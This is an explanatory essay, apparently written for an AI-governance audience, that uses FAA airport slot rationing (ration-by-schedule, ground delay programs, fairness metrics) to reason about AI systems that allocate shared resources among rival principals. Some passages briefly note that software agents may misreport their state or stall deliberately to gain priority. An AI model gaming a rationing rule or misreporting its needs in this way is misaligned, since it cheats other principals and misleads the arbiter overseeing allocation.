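# How an AI arbiter should allocate scarce priority among rival principals: lessons from airport slots

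## The allocation problem, and how airports ration landing times

Airport slot allocation means deciding which flights may use a runway, and when, at an airport that cannot take every flight airlines want to send there. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, has made these decisions for about fifty years, sometimes for one stormy afternoon and sometimes for a whole season. The airlines compete with one another, and each knows things about its own flights that the agency cannot observe. An AI system that allocates a scarce resource among rival users, such as teams sharing a computing cluster, faces the same difficulty with far less experience to draw on.

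Denver on July 29, 2026 is a typical case. As thunderstorms built, the FAA planned for landings to drop from 120 an hour to 42, then to 36, and to recover to 102 only in the evening, according to Deep Arrival's *Denver Airport Ground Stop and Delays Hit Travelers as Storms Build* (2026), a travel site's account of the agency's notices. The FAA put the average delay at 78 minutes and the longest at 146. United has a hub at Denver, and Southwest and Frontier also carry many passengers there. All three would rather land early in the storm than late, but there are not enough early landing times for all their flights.

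### An arbiter with rival principals

The *arbiter* is the person, agency or AI system that settles the order. Its *principals* are the parties it acts for and answers to, and here their interests conflict. A *claim* is a principal's demand for a particular piece of the resource, together with the reason for it. "Our flight was due at 4:05" is a claim, and so is "our flight has ninety passengers with onward connections". The airlines are the FAA's principals only in a loose sense, since the agency also answers to Congress and has its own duty to keep air travel safe. But it runs the landing queue for their use, and the operations researchers Ball, Hoffman and Vossen (2002) point out in *Optimization and Mediated Bartering Models for Ground Delay Programs* that its charter obliges it to treat flights on an equal basis.

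An ordinary AI assistant has one user, whom it can ask to resolve conflicting instructions. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents with different owners, describes what changes when several people give the instructions. It calls a session *multi-principal* if two or more independent principals each have at least one agent in it and none has authority over the others' agents. In its example, an engineer named Alice has a coding agent that patches a bug in two files that handle logins, while another engineer, Bob, has an agent that reorganizes the same files to remove duplication. Neither engineer can overrule the other. They can agree, follow a policy they accepted beforehand, or take the dispute to an arbiter they both recognize.

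Qian and colleagues consider many agents, each with its own principal, and warn that agents from different principals may have incentives to misreport the state of things. An arbiter is one agent with many principals, and it has even more reason to worry about what they tell it. If the FAA gave the earliest landing to whichever flight its airline called most urgent, every airline would call every flight urgent, and the FAA could not look inside their operations to check.

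An arbiter also cannot follow the standards that suit a loyal representative. The benchmark in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests an agent that acts for one principal while dealing with another party. The agent fails if it leaks its principal's secrets, gives way on price under pressure, or drafts a document that concedes what it held back in conversation. An arbiter that guarded United's bargaining position in this way would be cheating Southwest. An arbiter still owes every principal confidentiality, because it sees private data from all of them.

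The benchmark also includes cooperative requests from the principal, so that an agent cannot score well by declining everything. Declining does even clearer harm when an arbiter allocates landing times, because a landing time is worthless once it has passed. Under MPAC, if nobody settles a dispute in time, the system freezes the disputed files and blocks new changes to them. That is a sensible default for code, which can be changed later, but it would waste any landing time that passed during the freeze.

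### Two things called a slot

The FAA uses the word "slot" for two different resources. An *arrival slot* is a time at which one flight may land on a given day. The agency creates arrival slots when something, usually weather, has cut the landing rate, and they expire within hours. A *season-long slot* is a right to schedule a flight at a given time throughout a season at an airport with capped traffic. The FAA defines it as an authorization for one take-off or one landing at a constrained airport during a specific period. An airline with a season-long slot for 5:00 p.m. at LaGuardia may receive an arrival slot for 6:20 p.m. on a foggy day.

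The FAA's Air Traffic Control System Command Center, which manages the flow of traffic nationwide, handles arrival slots. European controllers also hold flights at their departure airports in bad weather. Some parts of the world run this daily rationing from one center, and others divide it among several authorities. CANSO, the trade body of air traffic control providers, calls these systems "centralised" and "distributed" in its *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM) Toolkit* (2026).

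Season-long slots are rarer in the United States than abroad. FAA's *Slot Administration* lists three slot-controlled airports: Kennedy and LaGuardia in New York, and Reagan National in Washington. At four others (O'Hare, Los Angeles, Newark and San Francisco), the agency reviews airlines' schedules. The U.S. Department of Transportation counts more than 200 airports worldwide with slot controls. International guidelines from IATA, the airlines' trade body, sort airports into three levels. A Level 1 airport generally has enough capacity for its traffic. At Level 2, airlines voluntarily adjust their timetables with the help of a facilitator. At Level 3, demand exceeds capacity by so much that a coordinator must allot the slots. The FAA is the coordinator in the United States, though the Transportation Secretary's office holds legal authority over parts of the program.

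The two resources become linked when a season's timetable is too full. For summer 2026, airlines planned more than 3,080 flights at Chicago O'Hare on peak days, 14.9% more than the summer before. In an April press release, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Takes Action to Prevent Endless Delays* (2026), the FAA announced a limit of 2,708 a day. The FAA (2026) explained in a formal notice that disruption at O'Hare spreads to other airports, and that the agency then has to fall back on rationing traffic day by day. If it lets airlines schedule too many summer flights, it has to impose more delays once the season starts.

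### How a ground delay program runs

A *ground delay program* (GDP) holds flights at their departure airports because the destination cannot land them all on time. For example, a flight that would otherwise circle near Denver waits at its gate in Chicago. According to the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, a program must cover all aircraft bound for the affected airport from airports in the contiguous United States and from some in Canada. The FAA promises an "equitable assignment of delays to all system users", but the document does not explain what makes an assignment equitable.

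Airlines write their timetables for good weather, according to Ball and Vossen's *Resource Rationing and Exchange Methods in Air Traffic Management*, so a day of low cloud can leave an airport short of capacity even if no one has scheduled carelessly. When a shortage is forecast, the Command Center confers with the control facilities and the airlines, estimates how many aircraft the runways can take each hour, and decides whether to run a program and at what rate. FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), the agency's manual for its own staff, sets out this procedure. A prediction tool called SMART is meant to give the agency earlier warning of where congestion will arise.

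The planners then divide the reduced capacity into a sequence of arrival slots, 42 an hour at Denver's reduced rate. They also set the program's scope, meaning which departures it covers. NBAA's *Ground Delay Program*, a guide from the US business-aviation association, explains that planners can define the scope by distance or by control region. Flights already in the air are exempt, and so are flights from beyond a set distance. These exemptions are practical, but they shift the delay onto the remaining flights.

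Software next assigns slots to flights in the order of the original timetable, a rule called ration-by-schedule. A flight's departure time is its arrival slot minus its flying time, so a two-hour flight with a 5:20 p.m. slot must leave at 3:20 p.m., Denver time, even if its passengers were aboard at 2:00. The FAA wants crews to leave as close to that time as they can, because a flight that arrives early or late disrupts the sequence for other flights.

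The airlines can then rearrange their own flights among these slots. An airline with slots at 4:10 and 4:50 may give the earlier one to whichever of its flights needs it more, provided that flight can arrive by then. It may also cancel a flight and move the passengers to another. The FAA manual allows the Command Center to refuse swaps when landing rates are changing rapidly, when the workload is too heavy, or when the manager in charge thinks it appropriate. If the Command Center suspends swapping altogether, it must announce this and estimate when swapping will resume.

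When storms crossed New York on July 17, 2019, airlines cancelled 565 departures and 535 arrivals, compared with 784 delays, according to the FAA's *FAQ* on weather delays. When a flight is cancelled or is too late to use its arrival slot, the slot is left empty. A procedure called compression moves other flights up to fill the empty slots and compensates the airline that released them.

When the weather differs from the forecast, the Command Center revises the program. At Denver it also imposed a ground stop, which barred flights to the airport from taking off in the nearest regions between 2:34 and 4:00 p.m. The agency's notice showed that this raised the average delay from 30 minutes to 71, and Deep Arrival relayed a warning that more stops and revisions would probably follow. If many flights have diverted to other airports, the Command Center can give them priority over the rest.

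The FAA's *SWAP An Airline Perspective*, an airline's presentation for controllers, commends programs with a low landing rate because they can reduce holding and diversions if the weather forecast was accurate. If the forecast was too pessimistic, the unused landing capacity cannot be recovered, because aircraft at gates two hours away cannot use a runway that reopens early.

### The division of labor between agency and airlines

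Airlines began taking over in the middle of a program in the 1990s, under *collaborative decision making* (CDM), the US arrangement in which airlines share flight data with the FAA and control how they use the slots it allots to them. Before CDM, flow managers changed the routes and times of individual flights to suit the system as a whole. Ball and colleagues report that the managers worked from outdated records full of omissions and errors, and that airlines had good reason not to report cancellations because they could forfeit the slots.

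In 1993 an experiment tested whether more up-to-date schedules from the airlines would change the agency's decisions. The next year, in exercises with human participants, the new approach cut assigned delay by 10 to 40%, according to the FAA. Because the figures come from those exercises and were reported in the program's own history, they are better evidence of why the parties went ahead than of what CDM later saved. The program formally began in 1995.

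The central idea of Collaborative Decision Making (CDM) is that the FAA divides the slots among airlines, and each airline decides which of its flights use them. Fearing and Barnhart describe the FAA under CDM as a mediator that leaves as much of the decision as possible to individual airlines.

A small example shows why the agency stops where it does. Suppose flight A was due at 4:00 and flight B at 4:05, and the only slots left are 4:10 and 4:30. If A goes first, A waits 10 minutes and B waits 25. If B goes first, B waits 5 minutes and A waits 30. The total is 35 minutes either way. Ball and colleagues prove more generally that a planner who minimizes the weighted cost of delay fills the same slots and reaches the lowest possible total delay, whatever positive weights the flights carry. An arbiter can therefore use total delay to choose which slots to fill, but it offers almost no guidance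 on which flight should get each one.

Those 35 minutes can do much more harm to one flight than to the other. If B's crew has to fly out again at once and A's aircraft has finished for the day, B should go first. When both flights belong to the same airline, that airline can make the switch itself. To choose as well as the airline does, the FAA would need to know the passenger connections, aircraft rotations and crew schedules behind every flight in the program, and Ball and colleagues argue that only the airlines know these. CDM helps less when A belongs to United and B to Frontier, because somebody still has to choose between them and neither airline has a reason to understate its need.

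FAA's *CDM Membership* limits membership to aviation organizations that meet its data-sharing criteria. In return, members get real-time information and a voice in the process. The industry still owns the data, and nobody may release them without approval from whoever supplied them. Rivals will give an arbiter facts they would not give each other, but only on terms like these.

### How far the comparison holds

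Airports are a good place to study such rules because the same parties keep coming back. An airline that does badly in one storm will be in the queue again within weeks and will remember how it was treated. The participants are also experts. Traffic managers from the airlines and the FAA worked out the rules for allotting and reassigning slots in long war-gaming sessions, then worked under them for several years before Ball and colleagues wrote their analysis. The results are measured in minutes of delay, which anyone with the records can add up for each airline. Minutes are a poor measure of harm, as flights A and B show, but most disputes over a scarce resource produce nothing as easy to count.

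Ball and colleagues caution that "what is deemed fair in one environment may be undesirable in another", and aviation is unusual in having few players. Nine airlines operated all of LaGuardia's slots in summer 2025, and Delta and American together had 79% of them, based on figures in the View from the Wing blog post *FAA Lets Airlines Keep New York Airport Slots Without Flying*. Thousands of users of an AI service cannot meet and rehearse a rule until they trust it, as nine airlines can, and most would never learn the rule well enough to object to it.

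The FAA can also compel airlines to comply. Federal law gives it authority over the use of the airspace, no airline can opt out of a GDP, and at O'Hare the agency cut back a timetable that airlines had already planned. An AI arbiter will usually have only the authority its principals have granted, and a principal who dislikes the outcome may be able to leave. Airlines may accept rationing partly because they cannot leave the system, and it is hard to tell from the record how much of their apparent consent this explains.

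The most important difference for an AI arbiter is that claims in aviation exist before a dispute begins. Airlines publish their schedules well ahead, so nobody can invent a flight that was due at 4:05 during a storm. One of the cases Qian and colleagues include is a computing cluster where the agents of competing teams negotiate over whose jobs run first. These teams publish no schedule and make claims as needs arise, in whatever words they choose, so an arbiter would have to decide what counts as a claim before ranking any.

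## Choosing the order in which claims are served

An arbiter with more claims than good slots needs a basis for ranking the claims. It could rank arriving flights by their scheduled arrival times, their airlines' latest estimates, or the number of people aboard, or it could draw lots. The FAA first used the airlines' latest estimates, but later switched to the original timetable because an airline that truthfully reported a delay lost its place in the queue.

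### Ranking by latest estimate

Until 1981 the FAA let aircraft take off whenever they were ready and stacked them in holding patterns if the destination was congested. A strike by air traffic controllers that year forced the agency to start holding flights on the ground instead, according to *Optimization Model with Fairness Objective for Air Traffic Management* (Butler, 1998), a master's thesis written while the rule was changing.

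The FAA's original procedure, Grover-Jack, sorted flights by their latest estimated time of arrival and assigned them landing slots in that order, spaced to fit the reduced landing rate. In Butler's illustration, bad weather cuts the rate at Reagan National from 30 landings an hour to 15, so flights due two minutes apart land four minutes apart in the same order.

A timetable of six flights makes the rules easy to compare. Airline A operates flights A1 and A2, airline B operates B1 and B2, and airline C operates C1 and C2. The flights are due two minutes apart, starting at 12:00. Low cloud halves the landing rate, leaving slots every four minutes from 12:00 to 12:20. If every flight is running on time, the latest estimates match the timetable, and Grover-Jack produces delays of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 minutes.

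Now suppose A2 develops a fault and cannot arrive before 12:12. Once A reports this, A2 has the latest estimated arrival of the six and goes to the back of the queue.

| Flight | Due | Slot with no fault (delay) | Grover-Jack slot after A reports the fault (delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 12:00 | 12:00 (0 min) | 12:00 (0 min) |
| B1 | 12:02 | 12:04 (2 min) | 12:04 (2 min) |
| A2 | 12:04 | 12:08 (4 min) | 12:20 (16 min) |
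| C1 | 12:06 | 12:12 (6 min) | 12:08 (2 min) |
| B2 | 12:08 | 12:16 (8 min) | 12:12 (4 min) |
| C2 | 12:10 | 12:20 (10 min) | 12:16 (6 min) |

The fault caused 8 of A2's 16 minutes of delay. The other 8 are the *double penalty*, the extra delay a flight suffers because its airline truthfully reported that it was already late. Total delay is 30 minutes in both columns, but A now bears 12 minutes more, while C bears 8 fewer and B 4 fewer. In Butler's own example, with six landings an hour, a 30-minute mechanical delay drops a flight from first place to eighth and adds another 40 minutes to its delay.

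Airlines responded by deliberately withholding news of mechanical problems, according to Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last?* (2012), a business school's account of research on landing slots. An airline that said nothing could sometimes land another of its flights in the affected flight's slot. If it had none ready, the slot went unused while other airlines' aircraft waited. Airlines also gained little by reporting a cancellation. In one of Butler's tables, an airline cancels a flight and its remaining flights save a total of 10 minutes, while a rival's flights save 20.

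### Ranking by original schedule

Ration-by-schedule (RBS), which replaced Grover-Jack, orders flights by their original scheduled arrival time. The software gives the first flight without a slot the earliest free slot at or after its scheduled time, and repeats until every flight has one. Real programs also have to allow for flights that are airborne or exempt.

This calculation uses nothing that an airline reports on the day, as Ball, Vossen and Hoffman stress in *An Analysis of Resource Rationing Methods for Collaborative Decision Making*. The six flights therefore get the slots in the table's "no fault" column whether or not A2 has a fault. If A2 has a fault, it cannot use its 12:08 slot, but airline A keeps the claim to that slot and can trade it through compression.

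A can keep the claim because the slot belongs to the airline, not the flight. Ball and colleagues report that airlines generally agree this is a fair way to ration arrivals. Butler had already found that the airlines agreed the order should be set by the original time, not the latest estimate.

RBS ranks flights by a fact settled before the shortage, so an airline can't improve its rank by lying about today's flight or harm it by telling the truth. The system therefore doesn't depend on airlines being honest or on the FAA catching them when they lie. An AI arbiter dividing a computing cluster among research teams could get the same protection by ranking jobs according to reservations logged before the cluster filled up. If it instead used each team's current estimate of when its data would be ready, it would repeat the flaw in Grover-Jack by sending a team that admitted its dataset was late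 to the back of the queue.

### Shaping the schedule in advance

The airline also reports its own timetable, only months earlier. Suppose C had published C1 at 12:03 instead of 12:06. C1 would then rank ahead of A2 and land at 12:08, four minutes sooner, and A2 would slip to 12:12. But C would have to sell and operate the earlier time all season without knowing which days would bring low cloud, which is a lot to take on to save four minutes on occasional days.

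The incentives a rationing rule creates probably matter more when shortages are predictable. Manley (2008), in *Minimizing the Pain in Air Transportation*, observes that the FAA had come to run ground delay programs routinely at airports with too many scheduled arrivals, not only in bad weather. An airline that expects rationing on most afternoons has good reason to plan its timetable around it. Manley argues that any rationing rule will, over time, influence which flights airlines schedule and which aircraft they buy.

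Flights that appear after the FAA has planned the program, called *pop-ups*, avoid the schedule order altogether. Vossen, Ball and colleagues (2003) report in *A General Approach to Equity in Traffic Flow Management* that the FAA gives a pop-up about the same delay as flights due around the same time. They warn that nobody checked how many pop-ups each airline produced, so an airline could gain by generating many.

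The FAA also gives exempt flights slots first, ahead of the schedule order, and fits the other flights around them. It has a sound reason for exempting distant flights, because a coast-to-coast flight would have to take its ground delay five or six hours before landing, when the forecast is least certain. But airlines that fly mostly short routes end up with more of the delay. Vossen and colleagues examined eight programs at Boston in early 2001 and compared each airline's delay with what it would have been under RBS with no exemptions. The exemptions added an average of 11.7 minutes per flight for US Airways and 18.2 for a smaller carrier.

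The proposed remedy was to count the slots used by an airline's exempt flights against that airline's share. In a recalculation of the same programs, this cut the extra delay to 3.4 minutes for US Airways and 5.4 for the smaller carrier. It worked less well for a medium-sized airline with about 60% of its flights exempt. The airline's remaining flights absorbed the delay that the exempt flights had avoided, and more of them waited three hours or longer.

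Even an accurate schedule preserves old advantages. In the six-flight example, A's flights wait an average of 2 minutes, B's 5 and C's 8, because A has the earliest times and the backlog grows as the program continues. In a mathematical model by Sherry et al. (2009), the chance of an equitable split among airlines under this kind of rule was less than 10%, and more competition lowered it further. How much these differences should matter depends on the measure of fairness. At capped airports, historic rights usually let airlines keep their scheduled times from one season to the next, so an airline that began serving the airport late and took the leftover times may be at a disadvantage in every storm.

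Other claimants have no long-published schedule to rank by. Chin, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Protocol-Based Congestion Management for Advanced Air Mobility*, expect operators of air taxis and delivery drones to schedule flights at short notice and to be unable or unwilling, for privacy reasons, to share their plans. An AI arbiter could have its principals register claims in advance, but a software agent can register thousands of claims in a second for work it may never do. Ranking by registration date would make sense only if registering cost something, as publishing a flight does, or if unused claims counted against whoever filed them.

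### What ranking by schedule minimizes

Ball and colleagues proved that RBS is the best possible order by one exact standard. The delay of a flight *f*, written *d*(*f*), is its slot time minus its scheduled time. For any allocation, let *a*ᵢ be the number of flights delayed by exactly *i* minutes, and let *D* be the largest delay. The theorem is that RBS *lexicographically* minimizes the list

(*a*_D, *a*_{D−1}, …, *a*₁, *a*₀).

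"Lexicographically" means comparing allocations the way a dictionary orders words, one position at a time. The comparison starts with the longest delay in either allocation, and the allocation with fewer flights delayed that long is better. If they tie, the comparison moves to the next-longest delay, and so on. No other assignment of flights to slots beats RBS in this comparison.

The proof works by swapping pairs of flights. Suppose an arbiter breaks schedule order by landing C1 at 12:08 and A2 at 12:12. C1 waits 2 minutes and A2 waits 8. If they swap slots, A2 waits 4 minutes and C1 waits 6. The total is still 10 minutes, but the longer wait falls from 8 minutes to 6. A swap improves the list in this way whenever an earlier-due flight lands after a later-due one that could have used either slot. Repeating such swaps until none are left produces schedule order.

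Under RBS, one flight's delay can be shortened only by making another flight wait longer than the first originally did. In the example, C2 waits 10 minutes. Moving it up to 12:16 would cut its wait to 6 minutes, but B2 would have to take the 12:20 slot and wait 12.

Vossen and colleagues call it "remarkable" that a rule worked out in practical war games has such well-studied properties, and suggest that the parties may have agreed on it because of them. The theorem cannot confirm that explanation, because RBS also ended the double penalty, which gave the airlines another strong reason to prefer it.

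The same theorem covers the accrued-delay rule, which gives a contested resource to the flight with the most accrued delay. A memorandum to an FAA–industry working group proposed this rule in 2000. In Ball and colleagues' formalization, the arbiter takes the earliest free slot, calculates how late each eligible flight would be if it landed then, and gives the slot to the flight with the longest delay. At 12:08 in the example, A2 would be 4 minutes late, C1 2 minutes late and B2 on time, so A2 gets the slot. Because the arbiter compares all the flights at the same slot time, the most delayed flight is always the one that was due first. At a single airport, the rule therefore produces the same order as RBS.

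This equivalence assumes that every flight can still make its scheduled time. If A2 cannot arrive before 12:12, it is not a candidate for 12:08, and C1 gets that slot. At 12:12 A2 would be 8 minutes late, compared with 4 for B2 and 2 for C2, so A2 goes next and avoids the double penalty. Under the accrued-delay rule, a flight gains priority by having waited, whatever the cause. Ball and colleagues intend the rule to count delays from mechanical faults as well as those from air traffic control. This is harmless if nobody wants to be late, but an arbiter using the rule among software agents would have to watch for agents that stalled deliberately to improve their rank.

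The theorem is also limited as an argument for RBS because it counts each flight separately, ignoring which airline owns it, and assumes that every flight will operate. Vossen and colleagues point out that a delay of more than two hours can make a flight not worth flying. In a long, severe program, an airline whose slots come near the end may receive very few it can use.

### Orders that reward something else

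Serving the flights with the most passengers first can reduce total passenger delay. Manley simulated programs at the three main New York airports using flights from 2007, and found that this rule cut total passenger delay by 23% at Newark, 20% at LaGuardia and 15% at Kennedy compared with RBS. The rule favors large aircraft, and Manley expects that it would eventually lead airlines to buy bigger planes and fly them less often, which would relieve congestion. But only the airlines know which passengers have connections, and a small plane full of connecting passengers could matter more than a large one whose passengers are all ending their trips there.

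Another option is to serve the longest flights first. *Ground Delay Program Planning Under Uncertainty Based on the Ration-by-Distance Principle* shows that this minimizes expected total delay under certain assumptions about how the FAA revises its programs. The order matters because the forecast may be wrong; if the landing rate were known in advance, total delay would be the same in any order. If the weather clears early, short-haul flights still at their gates can leave at once and use the extra capacity, but a long-haul flight that has already waited out its delay cannot recover that time. Taken to the extreme, the rule treats short-haul flights badly, so the paper proposes a constrained version.

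An arbiter can also use rank to encourage investment. The FAA has proposed "best-equipped, best-served", which gives priority to aircraft with advanced navigation equipment. Churchill, Ball and colleagues (2011), in *Integrating best-equipped best-served principles in ground delay programs*, tested it on Newark traffic, assuming a second runway that only equipped aircraft could use in poor visibility. Their mildest method went through both runways' slots in time order and gave each to the earliest-due flight able to use it. Equipped flights that moved to the second runway left room for others on the main one. A method with a stronger incentive placed all equipped flights first, each in the earliest available slot on either runway. Churchill and colleagues expected this to leave some second-runway slots unused while unequipped flights waited. They leave open whether an unequipped flight should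 ever be worse off so that an equipped one can benefit.

The result of a lottery doesn't depend on the characteristics of the flight or its airline, so nobody can improve their odds by making a better case. The FAA has used lotteries for season-long slots, and its *High Density Traffic Airports* (2003) scheduled one at Reagan National for August 12 of that year. Under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), the draw set the order in which airlines chose. Each airline had five minutes to pick two slots or lose its turn. Any remaining slots were offered in further rounds in the same order, so an airline that drew an early place kept that advantage in every round. New entrants could take four slots in the first round, and the FAA reserved a quarter of the slots for them.

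Having more tickets improves a principal's chances in a lottery. Airlines new to the airport had to declare whether they shared ownership with another carrier, and an AI arbiter would need a similar check on principals who entered under several names. A lottery can also be harsh on the unlucky. If the FAA drew lots for each slot among whichever of the six flights could use it, A2 could lose four draws in a row and land at 12:20 through no fault of its own.

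Ball and Vossen describe a milder use of chance, *proportional random assignment*, which gives every flight a chance at each slot it could use. In their example, two United flights and three US Airways flights compete for five slots, and only the United flights can use the first. Each United flight gets a one-half chance of that slot and a one-eighth chance of each later one. Each US Airways flight gets a one-quarter chance of each of the last four. Every flight's chances add up to one, so every flight gets a slot. Ball and Vossen compared this method with RBS for programs at LaGuardia in early 2001 and found that airlines' shares were similar overall, with no systematic bias.

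The choice of order matters more when some claims will get nothing. In an airspace flow program, the FAA limits how many flights may cross a region of bad weather, and flights without a slot must be cancelled or fly around the region. Suppose all six flights need to cross but there are only three openings. RBS admits A1, B1 and A2, so C gets none. Vakili Pourtaklo (2009) criticizes RBS for this in *Preference Based Fair Allocation of Limited Resources* and designs a randomized method that gives every affected flight a positive share.

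In *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy*, Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) avoid the draw by scaling down each airline's holdings in proportion to the lost capacity. An airline with two of the original six places would be entitled to one of the remaining three. If scaling leaves an airline with a fraction of a place, an artificial currency settles the difference. Vossen and colleagues had earlier noted that an airline may be unable to use its full proportional share, because some of the slots may come before any of its flights can arrive.

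Rotation serves the airlines in turn. With the six flights, it produces the order A1, B1, C1, A2, B2, C2 and delays of 0, 2, 2, 8, 8 and 10 minutes. The total is again 30 minutes and the longest delay is still 10. Two flights wait 8 minutes, compared with one under RBS, so rotation loses the lexicographic comparison. But it narrows the gap between airlines. A's flights wait 8 minutes in total, B's 10 and C's 12, compared with 4, 10 and 16 under RBS.

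Equal turns suit participants with similar needs. If one airline has fifty flights waiting and another has one, rotation favors the smaller airline and tempts the larger one to present itself as several. Rotation also needs somebody to keep track of the turns, as *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (2025) points out. In that paper's simulation of air taxis, a controller at each intersection gives one flight corridor priority and switches priority to another every 400 seconds.

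### Several congested resources at once

A storm can restrict both an airport and the airspace leading to it. Suppose flight X must cross a restricted region and land 20 minutes later at a restricted airport. Flight Y uses only the region, and flight Z uses only the airport. The region has openings at 11:40 and 11:50, and the airport has slots at 12:00 and 12:10. X is due at the region at 11:39, one minute before Y, and at the airport at 11:59, one minute before Z.

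Schedule order puts X first in both places. X is then 1 minute late, and Y and Z are each 10 minutes late, for a total of 21 minutes. If X waits for the second opening instead, it is 11 minutes late and the others are on time, for a total of 11. The first plan has the shorter maximum delay, but the second has about half the total delay. RBS minimizes both at a single airport, so the FAA never has to choose between them. An arbiter does have to choose in this example, as would an AI system scheduling jobs that each need both a processor and a data link.

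The proof by swapping also fails, because two flights that exchange landing slots must each cross the region at a different time, and a third flight may hold the opening one of them needs. Rationing a region of airspace also involves deciding which flights get in. As Vakili Pourtaklo explains, the FAA cannot cancel an airline's flight, so a ground delay program must give every flight a landing slot, but an airspace program can exclude some flights, which must then find another route.

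The accrued-delay rule came from an attempt to solve this problem. If the first restriction has already delayed a flight, the rule moves it up the queue at the second, so the same flight is less likely to lose time at every stage. But the results depend heavily on how the software applies the rule. Ball and colleagues compared two versions. One picked the earliest free slot and gave it to the flight that would be latest in it. The other picked the flight that would be latest in its own earliest available slot and gave it that slot. Both versions filled every slot and produced an average delay of 30 minutes, but the worst-delayed fifth of flights averaged 50 minutes with the first version and 103 with the second.

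The six-flight timetable shows how this can happen. B1, C1 and C2 all start with a prospective delay of 2 minutes if the software picks the flight first. Suppose it breaks ties in favor of the later flight. C2 then takes 12:12 and C1 takes 12:08, both before the software has placed A2. B2 now faces an 8-minute delay and takes 12:16, and B1 takes 12:04. A2 was due third and has no fault, but only the 12:20 slot is left.

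Ball and colleagues suggest applying the minimax standard directly to complicated cases by having a computer search for the allocation with the best list of delays. But *Regulation Zero 2* (2026), a paper on planning several traffic restrictions together, argues that methods assigning delays to individual flights typically require extensive re-engineering, testing and certification of existing systems, and make it harder for controllers to use their own judgment. Its method instead restricts whole streams of traffic, planning the restrictions one after another to keep each from creating the need for the next.

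## Choosing a measure of fairness and counting its cost

The argument for ration-by-schedule (RBS) is based on the delays of individual flights. But an airline is affected by the combined delay of all its flights, and a passenger only by the delay of their own. An arbiter can't judge whether an allocation is fair until it decides whether to even out delay across flights, airlines or passengers.

In the six-flight timetable, RBS gives airlines A, B and C 4, 10 and 16 minutes of delay, and rotation gives them 8, 10 and 12. Rotation comes closer than any other assignment to an equal ten minutes each. An exactly equal split is impossible because, with slots four minutes apart, A's total is always a multiple of four.

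Under rotation, C1 lands at 12:08 and A2 at 12:12. RBS swaps these two landings and is otherwise identical. A can complain that rotation puts A2 behind a flight due two minutes later merely because A1 had landed on time. C can complain that RBS makes it wait four times as long as A for the same number of flights. Both complaints are accurate. RBS is closer to A's view because it treats an airline's priority as just the "sum" of its flights' priorities, as Vossen and colleagues put it.

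### Flights, airlines and passengers

In *Flight and passenger efficiency-fairness trade-off for ATFM delay assignment*, Montlaur and Delgado (2020) reviewed the fairness measures researchers have used. Most compare flights, and a growing number compare airlines. Few compare passengers, because the necessary data are hard to get during operations.

The simplest flight measure is the longest delay, max *d*(*f*), where *d*(*f*) is the delay of flight *f*. RBS and rotation tie at 10 minutes, but RBS does better when the tie is broken by comparing the next-longest delays, because its third-longest is 6 minutes instead of 8.

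For airlines, the usual quantity is the average delay per flight. If airline *w* has *n*_w flights, its average is

*D*_w / *n*_w, where *D*_w is the sum of *d*(*f*) over the airline's flights.

Jacquillat and Vaze minimize the largest airline average, then the second largest, and so on. They apply this to timetable changes, so they average the minutes by which flights move. The averages are 8, 5 and 2 minutes under RBS and 6, 5 and 4 under rotation, so rotation is better by this measure. The same principle favored RBS when applied to flights instead of airlines.

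Manley and Sherry compare an airline's share of the delay with its share of the flights:

*E*_w = −log [ (*D*_w / *D*) / (*n*_w / *n*) ],

where *D* is the total delay and *n* the number of flights in the program. A score of zero means that the two shares match, and a positive score means that the airline got off lightly. With natural logarithms, RBS scores A at 0.92, B at 0 and C at −0.47. Rotation brings A down to 0.22 and C up to −0.18.

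Other measures take some allocation as the ideal and add up deviations from it. For flights, Montlaur and Delgado add up |*t*(*f*) − RBS(*f*)|, the gap in minutes between each flight's landing time and the time RBS would have given it. Vossen and colleagues compare airlines instead. They number the slots and, for each airline, add up the squared differences between the numbers of the slots RBS would give it and the numbers of those it receives. They borrowed the idea from factory scheduling, replacing products with airlines. In the original problem, a plant making several products tries to keep each one close to its ideal rate of production.

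Measures of this kind use RBS as the ideal, so RBS gets a perfect score. They can show how far another plan departs from current practice, but they can't be used to judge whether C's complaint about current practice itself is valid. Similarly, an arbiter will always pass a test of its own rule if the measure uses that rule as the ideal.

They can also count an improvement as unfairness. Suppose C2 is a large aircraft with 300 passengers and the other five flights carry 60 each. Passenger-minutes are the sum of *p*(*f*) × *d*(*f*), where *p*(*f*) is the number of passengers on flight *f*. The total under RBS is 4,200, including 3,000 for C2. If C swaps its own two flights, C2 lands at 12:12 and waits 2 minutes, while C1 lands at 12:20 and waits 14. The total falls to 2,280.

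| Measure | RBS | Rotation | RBS after C's swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total flight delay (minutes) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Longest flight delay (minutes) | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Average delay for A, B, C (minutes) | 2, 5, 8 | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 5, 8 |
| Flights' deviation from RBS (minutes) | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Airlines' squared deviation from RBS (slots) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Passenger-minutes | 4,200 | 4,200 | 2,280 |

C's swap doesn't affect A or B, and C doesn't have to tell the arbiter how many people are aboard. Yet by the flight measure it is twice as unfair as rotation, which took a slot from A. The airline measure handles the swap correctly because C still holds the same two slots. When principals can rearrange their own claims, an arbiter should judge fairness by what each principal receives and leave the arrangement to them. A ceiling below 14 minutes on individual delays would have prevented the swap.

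Even an arbiter that knew every passenger count could not have reduced passenger delay further here. Total flight delay is 30 minutes in any order, so the only way to save passenger-minutes is to land C2 earlier, and 12:12 is the first slot it can use. C owned that slot by luck. Under rotation, which treats the airlines most equally, C would hold 12:08 and 12:20. C2 is due at 12:10, so it could use only the later slot, and C could not help its passengers without a trade.

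C would also be stuck if it had only one flight. Vossen and colleagues raise this problem for private aircraft, which mostly have separate owners, and ask whether the FAA could reasonably treat them all as a single entity. The owners could not divide delay among themselves as an airline can among its flights. Many of an AI arbiter's principals may likewise have a single job to run and nothing to swap it with.

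### The price of fairness

The *price of fairness* is the efficiency that an arbiter gives up to make an allocation fairer. Montlaur and Delgado take the idea from earlier work by Bertsimas and colleagues. When efficiency means low delay, the price is

(delay under the fair plan − lowest possible delay) / lowest possible delay.

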